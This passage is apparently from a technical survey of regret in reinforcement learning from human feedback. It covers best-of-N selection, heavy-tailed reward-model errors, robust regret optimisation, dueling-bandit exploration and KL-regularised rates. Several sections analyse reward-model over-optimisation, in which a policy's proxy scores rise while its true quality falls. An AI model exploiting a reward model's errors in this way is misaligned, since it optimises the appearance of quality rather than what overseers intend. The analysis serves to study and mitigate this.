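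*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained a policy on one reward model and judged it with a stronger one that stood in for the true reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the first model's scores kept rising, but the stronger model's scores peaked and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation of a reward model. The Gaussian calculation can't produce this fall, so the errors it assumes must be too benign in some way.

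### Why heavy tails are worse

One candidate is the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose good responses have a true reward of 1, bad ones have a true reward of 0, and the two are equally common. When a response gets a very high score, either it is good and the error was large, or it is bad and the error was larger by 1. The odds that it is good depend on how much rarer the larger error is. The table gives these odds for three error distributions with a scale of 1. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom has much heavier tails than either.

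| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 90 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 13,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 290 million to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

With Gaussian errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence that a response is good. With Student's t errors, a score of 20 is almost no evidence, because an error of 20 is almost as likely as an error of 19. When N is large, some responses get scores this high, and best-of-N selects them.

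In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the general pattern for bounded rewards and errors independent of the reward. As N grows, the true reward of the chosen response rises to the maximum with Gaussian errors and levels off below it with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average for a random response.

Whether errors are independent of response quality matters as much as the tail of the error distribution. If errors are larger on bad responses than on good ones, the highest scores come mostly from bad responses, and even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N worse than a random pick. The usual accuracy tests can miss this because they average over all pairs. At N = 64, half of the chosen responses come from roughly the top 1% of scores, and errors there hardly affect that average. In one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues, a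 scorer whose choices got worse at large N still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

Such failures were rare when Gui and colleagues tested real reward models. With up to 256 answers per problem on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they found no clear decline as long as the reward model was given both question and answer. When one model was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points at N = 256. In a public dataset with 32 responses per prompt, the only clear declines were in code generation. These results are reassuring for small N, but a test with 32 responses can't detect a decline that starts at 500. In the simulations, errors with only slightly heavy tails (30 degrees of freedom) produced no decline by N = 512, although in theory one must eventually occur.

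### What best-of-N can guarantee

Developers rarely know the shape of the errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume only that the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is at most ε². They measure regret against a chosen good policy, and coverage by a number C. C is the ratio of the good policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, averaged over the good policy's responses. If the good policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in 16, C is 16.

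For any method that samples from the reference policy and consults the reward model, there are cases where the regret is at least ¼·ε√C. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most

C/N + ε√N.

The first term reflects the chance that none of the N samples is good enough, and it falls as N grows. The second comes from the reward model's errors. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the responses it returns is at most Nε², whose square root is ε√N. For example, a bad response might occur once in 1,000 samples and have a score that is too high by 1. It adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error. But with N = 1,000 it turns up in 63% of attempts, and best-of-N returns it if no other sample scores higher.

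The best compromise is an N of about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order (Cε²)^(1/3). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, that means about 137 samples and a regret of 0.12, whereas an optimal method would achieve ε√C = 0.04. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-N cannot reduce regret faster than ε^(2/3) for any N. If ε shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, halving the regret takes four times as many labels with an optimal method and eight times as many with best-of-N.

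The disadvantage doesn't arise with every comparator. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of ε√C if the probability ratio never rises far above its average. This condition holds when the comparator always gives the same response, or when it samples from the reference policy until a response is correct. Best-of-N does worse when quality is a matter of degree and the comparator favours the very best responses far more strongly than the good ones.

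For those cases, Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic selection method. It discards responses that score below a threshold and raises the probability of the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. In the example, it needs about 400 samples to reach a regret of order 0.04, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows further. But the right threshold depends on ε and C, which developers don't know. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall.

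Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that in those experiments a well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the pessimistic method on quality or the number of samples needed. They think the theory used the wrong measures. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not which response scores highest, and developers who collect only comparisons can't calculate that error because they never observe a true reward.

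They therefore measure the reward model's error by p, the share of random pairs that it puts in the wrong order. They judge the chosen response by its win rate, the probability that it beats a random response from the reference policy. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N has regret of order √(pC), up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can do better in general.

The two results don't conflict, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of a win. The difficult cases of Huang and colleagues involve rare responses with a large advantage in true reward. A response at the 99th percentile already wins 99% of its comparisons, so missing a far better one lowers the win rate by at most 0.01. A dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one also each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block prove that a small p does not guarantee a small loss of true reward. Their result is a good explanation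 of why best-of-N does well on leaderboards that count wins, but we can infer little from it about simple regret when a few responses matter much more than the others. If every response is simply right or wrong, all wins are the same size and the two analyses agree.

Even as measured by win rate, too large an N hurts performance because the error term is proportional to N·p. Sriraman and Block remove this effect by choosing at random from the top 1/M of the samples, which makes the error term M·p regardless of N. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, for example, the system returns one of the 20 highest-scoring responses. M still needs tuning, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

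Another way to soften the selection is to add random noise to each score before picking the highest. Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, do this to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model. They use Gumbel noise of scale t, which has the same effect as picking each sampled response with probability proportional to e^(score/t). As N grows, the result approaches the best policy under a KL penalty with weight t. The regret is at most of order

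tC + ε²/t + ε√C,

plus a term that vanishes for very large N. Too much noise wastes the information in the scores (the first term), and too little lets the reward model's errors decide (the second). At t = ε/√C all three terms are equal, and the total matches the lower bound of Huang and colleagues up to a constant.

The guarantee that this method is optimal depends on two strong assumptions. First, the number of samples must exceed roughly e^((1 + ε)/t) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, t is 0.0025 and the theorem requires about e^404 samples, which no computer could draw. Second, the reward model's errors must be Gaussian, which excludes the rare, large errors that hurt best-of-N most. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, a higher score always means a higher expected reward, so adding noise to the selection can only make the choice worse. However,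 Jain and colleagues report experiments in which softened selection kept its accuracy at values of N where best-of-N declined, so the method may work for reasons the theorem doesn't capture.

Of these assumptions, the pairwise error p is the easiest to check, because a developer can estimate it from fresh comparisons. But p is an average over typical pairs, while best-of-N selection depends on the top scores. A more direct test is to have people judge the responses that best-of-N returns at several values of N. Gui and colleagues do something similar where answers can be checked automatically, using half of the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test whether the limit helps.

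### Guarding against regret instead of low reward

Pessimism can also be excessive. A policy that maximises its worst plausible reward may hedge so much that it fails to use much of what the reward model has correctly learned. Wang and colleagues instead propose distributionally robust regret optimisation, which minimises the worst plausible regret. For each plausible reward function, they measure how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that function, and they train the policy to keep the largest shortfall small.

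Take three responses with estimated rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and suppose the errors in these estimates add up to at most 1 in absolute value. Working through the formulas gives three different policies:

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst expected reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest worst-case reward | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

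The second policy splits its probability equally between two responses, although one looks twice as good. If the first response turns out to be worth 2, the policy gives it only half the time and loses 0.75, which is worse than being greedy by this measure. The third policy also hedges, but it keeps more probability on the response that looks better.

Wang and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret yields at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case reward whenever the reward model ranks every response correctly. This theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the greedy policy has no regret when the ranking is correct, so hedging is unnecessary. They also compare the two methods when the ranking may be wrong. The bound for worst-case reward then depends on how heavily the best policy relies on poorly covered responses, while the bound for worst-case regret depends on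 how much the best policy differs from plausible alternatives, so any reliance they share cancels out. If the alternatives favour quite different responses, however, the regret bound can be larger.

The experimental evidence is more persuasive. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters on one reward model and evaluated it with a larger one, which agreed with the first on 85.7% of pairs. They recorded each method's highest improvement on the larger model's scale, averaged over five runs. Minimising worst-case regret reached 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training methods without worst-case protection. Maximising worst-case reward reached only 0.79. At the regret-based policy's peak, the reward model used in training scored its improvement 1.10 higher than the evaluator did, compared with a gap of 1.53 for GRPO. The new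 method therefore reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. The evaluator was itself a reward model, and someone has to consult it, or collect new human labels, to know when the peak has passed.

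## Regret while labels are being collected

A developer can collect labels while the policy is still learning by asking people to compare its current responses. A response that the reward model overrates then soon comes up for comparison, and the labels can correct the mistake. The disadvantage is that people have to read the bad responses during training.

### The loop and its regret

Each round of online learning has four steps:

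1. A prompt arrives, and the system picks two responses to it, often by sampling from the current policy.
2. A person reports which one is better.
3. The system adds this label to the earlier ones and refits the reward model.
4. It updates the policy, and the next round begins.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop as a contextual dueling bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and observes only which one wins. The context is the prompt, which determines how good each option is. The theory mostly assumes one label per round, but Liu and colleagues note that developers typically repeat the loop only a few times, collecting a large batch of labels each time.

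The regret of a round compares the best response y* with the average of the two responses shown, y and y′:

regret in one round = r(x, y*) − [r(x, y) + r(x, y′)]/2.

Cumulative regret is the sum of the regret in each of T rounds. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) also studies weak regret, which counts only the better of the two responses. If the best response is worth 1 and the system shows responses worth 0.9 and 0.5, the average regret is 0.3 and the weak regret is 0.1. Weak regret suits settings where the user reads both responses and keeps the better one.

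The average regret of a pair of responses is zero only when both are as good as the best response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler is then equally likely to choose either one. To learn which of two unequal responses is better, the system has to show someone the worse one, which incurs regret.

### Why regret grows as the square root of T

Suppose one prompt has two responses with a gap of Δ. The learner shows both until the vote is clear, then shows only the winner. By the voting formula for two responses, about 74/Δ² comparisons reduce the chance of a wrong decision to 1 in 10,000. Each comparison has a regret of Δ/2. Over T = 10,000 rounds this gives:

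| Gap Δ | Comparisons before the decision | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 300 | about 75 |
| 0.1 | about 7,400 | about 370 |
| 0.01 | no decision within 10,000 rounds | 50 |

Regret is largest at an intermediate gap, because a large gap is easy to detect and a tiny one hardly matters. Up to logarithmic factors, this worst-case gap is proportional to 1/√T, and the regret there is proportional to √T. No learner can avoid this growth, because T labels aren't enough to tell reliably which response is better when the gap is 1/√T. In at least one of the two possible cases, the learner therefore loses an amount of order 1/√T per round, which adds up to order √T over T rounds.

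With d features there are d such problems at once. Suppose each feature's weight is either +1/√T or −1/√T, and responses can have any combination of features. The T labels are too few to determine the signs, and each wrong sign adds about 2/√T to the regret per round, so the total regret is of order d√T. Bengs and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order when each feature can range from −1 to 1. If the feature vector has length at most 1, their lower bound is √(dT). Both bounds hold even for weak regret, so counting only the better response in each pair doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case.

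*Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) gives one method with regret of order d√T and another with regret of order √(dT log K), where K is the number of candidate responses per prompt. If a system draws 16 candidates and chooses two to show, log K is only 2.8, but the regret is then relative to the best of those 16, which may be far from the best possible response. If K grows exponentially with d, the two rates are the same.

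These bounds also limit the final policy's regret. If the developer stops after T rounds and picks one of the T policies at random, its expected simple regret is the cumulative regret divided by T, or about d/√T. Reaching a simple regret of ε then takes about d²/ε² labels. Unlike the bound for a fixed dataset, this one has no coverage factor, because the learner chose its own comparisons.

The √T rate is a worst case, as *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) notes about its own √T bound. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under stronger conditions, regret can stay bounded as T grows. The next section covers such cases.

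### Optimism and posterior sampling

Optimistic methods score a response by the highest reward that is plausible given the labels, the opposite of the pessimism used for fixed datasets. This can work online because an overrated response gets shown to labelers and loses comparisons, which lowers its estimated reward.

One of Saha and Gopalan's methods, Maximum-Informative-Pair, begins with some random comparisons. After that, it keeps every response that might still be the best, given the uncertainty in the estimated gaps, and shows the two whose gap is most uncertain. The proof of its regret bound has three parts:

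- With high probability, the error in any estimated gap is at most about (√d/κ)·u. Here u measures how little the past comparisons reveal about that gap, and κ is the smallest slope of s at the gaps the analysis allows.
- A response stays in the running only if the labels can't rule it out, so it falls short of the best one by at most about twice this error. The pair shown has the largest u, so the round's regret is at most a multiple of that pair's (√d/κ)·u.
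- After m comparisons that vary the same feature, u is about 1/√m for that feature. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is about 2√T, and with d features the u's add up to at most about √(dT).

Multiplying the sum of the u's by √d/κ gives a regret bound of d√T/κ. The factor 1/κ is the same slope penalty as in the parameter bounds, so this bound also grows exponentially with the gaps.

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, explores by random sampling instead. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it after each label. It draws one function from this distribution and shows the response that has the highest reward under that function. It therefore occasionally tries responses that are probably mediocre but might be excellent. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the standard version can explore too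 little, and adds a term that makes functions that predict high rewards more likely to be drawn. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) adapts the term to comparisons and proves regret of order d√T, the same as for optimism.

Posterior sampling also extends beyond linear rewards. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove a √T regret bound for sequences of actions and a broad class of value functions, though the regret is averaged over a prior distribution of problems rather than taken in the worst case. Liu and colleagues built a practical version of posterior sampling and tested it on language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. On a summarisation task, with an automated judge in place of people, it needed fewer labels to reach a given win rate than ordinary online training or two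 other exploration methods.

### How label noise enters the bound

The rate d√T doesn't mention the noise in the labels, but clear labels ought to help. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replace T with the total variance of the labels. If the first response in round t wins with probability p_t, let

S = sum over rounds of p_t(1 − p_t).

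With constants and logarithms left out, the regret of their method is at most d√S + d.

p(1 − p) is the variance of a label recorded as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 1/2, where the pair is evenly matched and the winner can't be predicted better than by chance. At p = 0.99 the label is almost known in advance, and its variance is 0.0099. Since S can't exceed T/4, the order of the bound is never worse than the usual d√T.

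The algorithm works in layers, each twice as precise as the one before, and starts every round at the first layer. If the gap between some pair of candidates is more uncertain than the layer allows, the algorithm shows that pair and uses the label to update the layer's estimates. Otherwise it discards the candidates that look clearly worse and moves to the next layer. When hardly any uncertainty remains, it shows the pair it estimates to be best. The algorithm estimates the noise by comparing past labels with the probabilities it predicts for them, and uses this estimate to decide which candidates are clearly worse. It can discard weak candidates sooner when the labels are consistent.

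This example assumes d = 10, T = 10,000, and the same odds for every comparison. The last column includes a factor that the short form of the bound omits. In the full theorem, the main term is (d/κ)√S.

| Better response wins | Variance of a label | d√S | (d/κ)√S, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0.2475 | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| 99% of the time | 0.0099 | about 100 | about 10,000 |

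If κ is treated as a constant, the near-certain labels reduce the bound by four fifths. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the slope of s at any gap equals p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the label. Odds of 99 to 1 require a gap of 4.6, where the slope is 0.0099. κ can therefore be at most 0.0099, which makes the bound five times larger.

As in the parameter bounds, a label gives little information about the size of a gap when the winner is nearly certain. The information in a label is the squared slope divided by the variance, and this ratio again equals p(1 − p) under the Bradley-Terry model. Di and colleagues also mention the extreme case of a judge who never errs, for which regret would be of order d. That judge's preference probability jumps from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero, which violates the theorem's assumption of a smooth curve with a positive slope.

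Their simulations suggest that the factor 1/κ is too pessimistic. They used five features, 32 candidates and 4,000 rounds, and multiplied a random weight vector of length 1 by 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Regret fell as the multiplier rose and the labels became clearer. At a multiplier of 4, the largest gap is at least 8, where the slope is about 0.0003, too small for the theorem to give a useful bound. The learner still did well, presumably because it only had to find the best candidate, not measure how bad the worst one was.

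*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) extends the idea to rewards learned by a neural network. The network turns each response into d features. The method tracks uncertainty only in the last layer's weights, and it weights each label by the inverse of its estimated variance. The regret bound is √(dT) + d√S, so it still grows with T when the labels have no noise. Oh and colleagues attribute the √(dT) term to errors in the features, which the network has to learn as labels come in.

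The assumptions are demanding. Rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the preference curve must have a slope bounded away from zero, and the true reward must be linear in some set of d features. The network's width must also grow at least as fast as T⁶, compared with T¹⁴ in earlier work. Ignoring constants, this is about 64 trillion units per layer at T = 200, whereas the experiments used networks 100 units wide. In the case most favourable to the method, a standard classification dataset turned into noiseless comparisons, one version had a regret of 0.017 at T = 200, compared with 0.199 without variance weighting.

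### Comparisons that reveal little

An optimistic learning algorithm can estimate that its uncertainty about a response is high and still fail to request feedback on it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that this can happen with VPO, XPO and SELM, three methods designed for language models. All three add a bonus for reward functions under which the policy could greatly outperform a fixed baseline policy.

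In the example for VPO, response A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. The reference policy produces each response a third of the time, and the baseline policy produces A more than half the time. VPO samples both responses in a comparison from its current policy. With probability 4/9, neither of the first two samples is A, so no label rules out the possibility that A has a reward of 0 and B or C has the maximum reward, r_max. The bonus favours this possibility because, under it, moving away from the baseline appears to increase reward the most.

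The next policy therefore chooses A with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(η·r_max)). It samples B and C again, and comparing them gives no information about A. With r_max = 1 and η = 10, VPO has at least a 16% chance of incurring KL-regularised regret of 0.5 or more in every round from the second to about the 11,000th. Li and Yan cite a penalty weight of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT. A weight of 0.02 means η = 50, and regret could then stay this high for more than 10²¹ rounds.

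Sampling one of the two responses from the reference policy, as XPO and SELM do, leads to a different failure. Suppose the three responses are worth 0, 10 and 8, and the reference policy gives the worthless one 9,998 times out of 10,000. Both good responses beat it more than 99.9% of the time. The learner's data is therefore an almost unbroken series of wins, which isn't enough to identify the better of the two. At η = 1, Li and Yan's theorem gives at least a 1 in 64 chance that this continues for 10,000 rounds, with a regret of at least 0.01 in each.

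These are worst cases, and the second has small constants. They also assume that each response's reward is unrelated to the others. A reward model with shared features might learn something about A from comparisons between B and C. Still, the examples show that a bonus for uncertainty is not enough if the comparisons don't reduce that uncertainty.

As a remedy, Li and Yan compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy just before it, and use the latest policy as the baseline for the bonus. The baseline then improves along with the learner, and each comparison addresses the uncertainty that led to the latest policy change. Feng and Fu also pair a newer policy with an older one in their posterior sampling method.

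The new scheme's regret grows as T^((1 + η)/(1 + 2η)), and its other factors grow only polynomially with r_max and the number of responses. At η = 50 the exponent is 0.505, almost the usual square root, and at η = 1 it is 2/3. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors unavoidably makes regret grow faster with T. Their bound assumes that the reference policy does not differ too much from human preferences. It also covers only a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and some terms grow with the square of the list's length. Because a language model can write an astronomical number of responses, the sampling rule is more useful there than the bound.

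### Raising the standard of comparison

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the exponential dependence on R_max, the range of the rewards. This dependence comes from the same slope penalty, which is severe when the response under test is compared with a much worse one.

The SE-POPO method changes the exploration bonus to favour a high probability of beating the current opponent instead of a high reward. It also trains the policy against a fixed opponent for a number of rounds, then uses the resulting policy as the opponent for the next set of rounds.

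Suppose the opponent starts 10 reward points below the best response. The best response beats it 99.995% of the time, and a response 3 points above it wins 95% of the time. A learner whose win rate is within 5 percentage points of the best possible may therefore still be 7 reward points short, but it has gained about 3. When that policy becomes the new opponent, the same accuracy in win rates yields another gain. After about R_max intervals, the opponent is good enough that win rates can be converted to rewards without an exponential factor.

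The number of labels needed is of order d·R_max⁷/ε², ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the set of possible reward functions. The proof assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, though Chen and colleagues extend it to more general models. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million, while e^10 is about 22,000. The new bound is smaller than one proportional to e^(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21, and smaller than one proportional to e^(2R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 7. The theorem shows that exponential growth in R_max is avoidable, but it doesn't guarantee that fewer labels are needed at moderate reward ranges.

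The measured gains are modest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, with a reward model supplying the labels. On new prompts from the same source, the win rate was 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test that uses a different AI judge and corrects for length, the figures were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%. The version of SE-POPO they trained omits part of the theoretical bonus, because computing it required too much extra sampling.

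In a separate experiment with iterative DPO, Chen and colleagues varied the opponent, sampling either both responses from the latest policy or one from the latest policy and one from the initial model. After the second iteration, the win rates against the initial model were nearly the same, at 87.0% and 86.8%, but the average reward was −3.35 with two current responses and −4.09 with the initial model as opponent. The problem with a weak opponent is that two policies can beat it equally often and still differ clearly in reward. After the third iteration, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%. The printed average rewards for that iteration contradict the text and appear to be swapped.

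## When regret falls faster than one over the square root of n

Researchers have proved that regret falls as 1/√n, as 1/n and exponentially in n, all for much the same training procedure. These results are consistent because they concern different losses and rest on different assumptions about how close the competing responses are.

### One vote, two rates

Suppose a developer compares two responses n times and keeps the one with more votes. By the voting formula, the worse response wins with probability at most about e^(−nΔ²/8) when the gap Δ is small. Keeping it costs Δ, so

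regret ≤ Δ·e^(−nΔ²/8).

If the gap Δ stays fixed while n grows, this bound shrinks to zero exponentially fast. A worst-case bound has to hold for every Δ, so for each n it is set by the Δ that makes this bound largest. That Δ is 2/√n, which gives a bound of about 1.2/√n.

| Comparisons | Bound if Δ = 0.5 | Worst gap | Bound at the worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.000002 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
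| 1,600 | 10⁻²² | 0.05 | 0.030 |

A normal approximation puts the largest actual regret at about 0.34/√n, which is lower than the bound but falls at the same rate, so the slow rate is not merely the result of a loose inequality. The largest regret falls this slowly because the hardest problem changes with n. With four times as many labels, the gap that produces the most regret is half as wide. Any particular pair of responses has a fixed gap, but the developer doesn't know it when setting the budget.

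### Why a KL penalty makes regret quadratic

When the developer chooses by vote, the choice switches from one response to the other as soon as the estimated gap crosses zero. A policy trained with a KL penalty shifts gradually as the estimated gap changes. If the reference policy picks each response half the time, the best policy under the penalty picks the first with probability s(η·g), where g is the true gap. The trained policy uses the estimated gap in the same formula, so a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in the probabilities.

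The KL-regularised value is a smooth function of those probabilities, and like any smooth function it is flat at its maximum. Small errors therefore cost very little. With η = 1 and a true gap of 1, overestimating the gap has these effects:

| Error in the estimated gap | KL-regularised regret |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.0037 |
| 0.1 | 0.00095 |

Halving the error cuts the regret to about a quarter. Since the typical error in an estimated gap shrinks as 1/√n, the regret shrinks as 1/n. At η = 1, the average regret in this example is about 1/(2n) whatever the gap, so it is about 0.01 after 50 comparisons. Near-ties don't raise the regret here, because the best policy under the penalty mixes nearly equal responses.

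Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved the general version for RLHF. Earlier proofs used only the fact that the trained policy is the best one for the estimated reward, which gives a regret proportional to the reward model's error and hence a 1/√n rate. By expanding the regularised value around its maximum, Zhao and colleagues obtained

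KL-regularised regret ≤ η × average of (estimated reward − true reward)².

The number of labels needed for a regret of ε is then of order 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, credit Tiapkin and colleagues with the first 1/ε rate in 2023, for a learner that explores sequences of actions before settling on a policy.

The average in this formula runs over responses from a policy somewhere between the trained one and the best one, and the labels may come from a quite different policy. Zhao and colleagues handle this in two stages. They first collect about η²D² labels on the reference policy's responses, where D measures how badly those responses cover the rest. This brings every reward error below about 1/η. They then train an intermediate policy and collect about η/ε labels on its responses. The total is of order

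η²D² + η/ε,

times a factor for the richness of the reward class and another that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. With η = 1, D² = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the two terms add up to 1,100. Had the coverage multiplied the second term, the result would have been 100,000. The method also suits the way developers buy labels, because it needs only one new model between the two batches.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* extends the faster rate from the KL divergence to any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere, provided that the responses' features are diverse enough.

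### Greedy sampling

The faster rate also holds online. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved that cumulative KL-regularised regret over T rounds can grow as log T. The learner receives numerical rewards and adds an optimistic bonus to uncertain responses. If the regret in round t is about c/t, the total is about c·log T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises log T by half, while √T grows tenfold.

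Wu and colleagues then showed that comparisons are enough and that the bonus is unnecessary. Their method, greedy sampling, fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and uses its estimates without any bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Unlike the greedy policy described earlier, which always gives the top-scoring response, this policy chooses at random, with the probabilities that are best under the KL penalty. Online, the learner compares one response from this policy with one from the reference policy, and its regret grows as log T. With a fixed dataset, the method needs on the order of 1/ε labels.

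This works because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under any reward function gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times as often as the reference policy does. At η = 1, a response that the reference policy gives once in 100 attempts still appears at least once in about 272. An underrated response therefore continues to be sampled and compared, and the labels correct the mistake. Without the penalty, the best policy would give a single response every time, and the learner could stop getting data on the others.

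The log T result is consistent with the √T lower bound for dueling bandits because the two use different definitions of regret. The lower bound applies to the true reward lost on both responses in each pair. Wu and colleagues measure only the policy that produces the first response, and they compare it with a target that, by design, gives worse responses some of the time. For someone who reads both responses throughout training, the total loss may grow in proportion to T.

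The constants are large. For a fixed dataset and Bradley-Terry labels, the theorem of Wu and colleagues asks for

n ≥ 6η·e^(2η+1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε

labels, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures how well the data cover the reference policy's responses. The table uses C = 1, which means perfect coverage, with N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

| η | Labels the theorem requires |
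|---|---|
| 1 | 119,000 |
| 5 | 1.8 billion |
| 10 | 78 trillion |

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. They also cover general preferences, where people's choices need not follow any reward and can be circular. The 1/ε rate still holds, but at η = 1 the sample requirement is about 800 times larger than for Bradley-Terry labels.

### When the penalty is weak

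The most recent analysis of greedy sampling still has the exponential factor. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, bound its regret under the Bradley-Terry model by a multiple of

η·e^(2η)·log T·log(N·T/δ).

This improves on the online bound of Wu and colleagues, which also grows with the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times the learner's earlier data can fail to predict the reward of a new prompt and response. The eluder dimension can be huge for flexible reward models. Wang and colleagues avoid it by noting that any two policies the learner might use give each response probabilities within a factor of e^(2η) of each other. A reward model that was accurate on past policies' responses is therefore also accurate on the next policy's, up to that factor.

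The bound for optimistic methods contains the eluder dimension instead of an exponential in η. Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2η)·log T is smaller than the eluder dimension. At T = 10,000 and an eluder dimension of 1,000, this requires η below about 2.3. Even an eluder dimension of a million raises the limit only to about 5.8. At η = 50, roughly InstructGPT's setting, e^(2η) is about 10⁴³. Rewards that span more than one unit increase the greedy bound further, because the exponent scales with η times the range of the rewards.

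Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off on a toy problem with three prompts, three responses, five candidate reward functions and numerical rewards. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic method when η was small or moderate, and higher regret when η was large. In an earlier simulation by Wu and colleagues, with six responses and η = 1, greedy sampling did slightly worse than the optimistic method. The size of the bonus may explain the difference, as a large bonus wastes rounds on exploration that the penalty already provides. Both simulations are too small to show how large η must be for the optimistic method to have lower regret in a language model.

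Optimism and pessimism can remove the explicit exponential factor, but they can't preserve the 1/n rate at every penalty strength. Ji, Zhao and colleagues show this for a single prompt with K possible responses and noisy numerical rewards. Their optimistic learner has regret of order ηK·log²T when η is below √(T/K), and of order √(KT) above that. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find the same switch for a fixed dataset. With S prompts, A responses to each and a coverage factor C, let X = S·A·C. Their pessimistic method has regret of order

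- η·X/n when η is below about √(n/X);
- √(X/n) when η is above it.

C is the largest factor by which the best policy under the penalty raises any response's probability, so it can itself grow as the penalty weakens. At the switch, both expressions equal 1/η. The fast rate therefore begins only once regret has fallen to about 1/η. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues from 2024 has the same form: apart from the richness of the reward class, no method can need fewer than about

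min(η/ε, 1/ε²)

labels in the worst case. For ε = 0.01 this is 100 at η = 1, 5,000 at η = 50, and 10,000 for any η above 100. At the penalty strength of InstructGPT, the fast rate would at best halve the number of labels.

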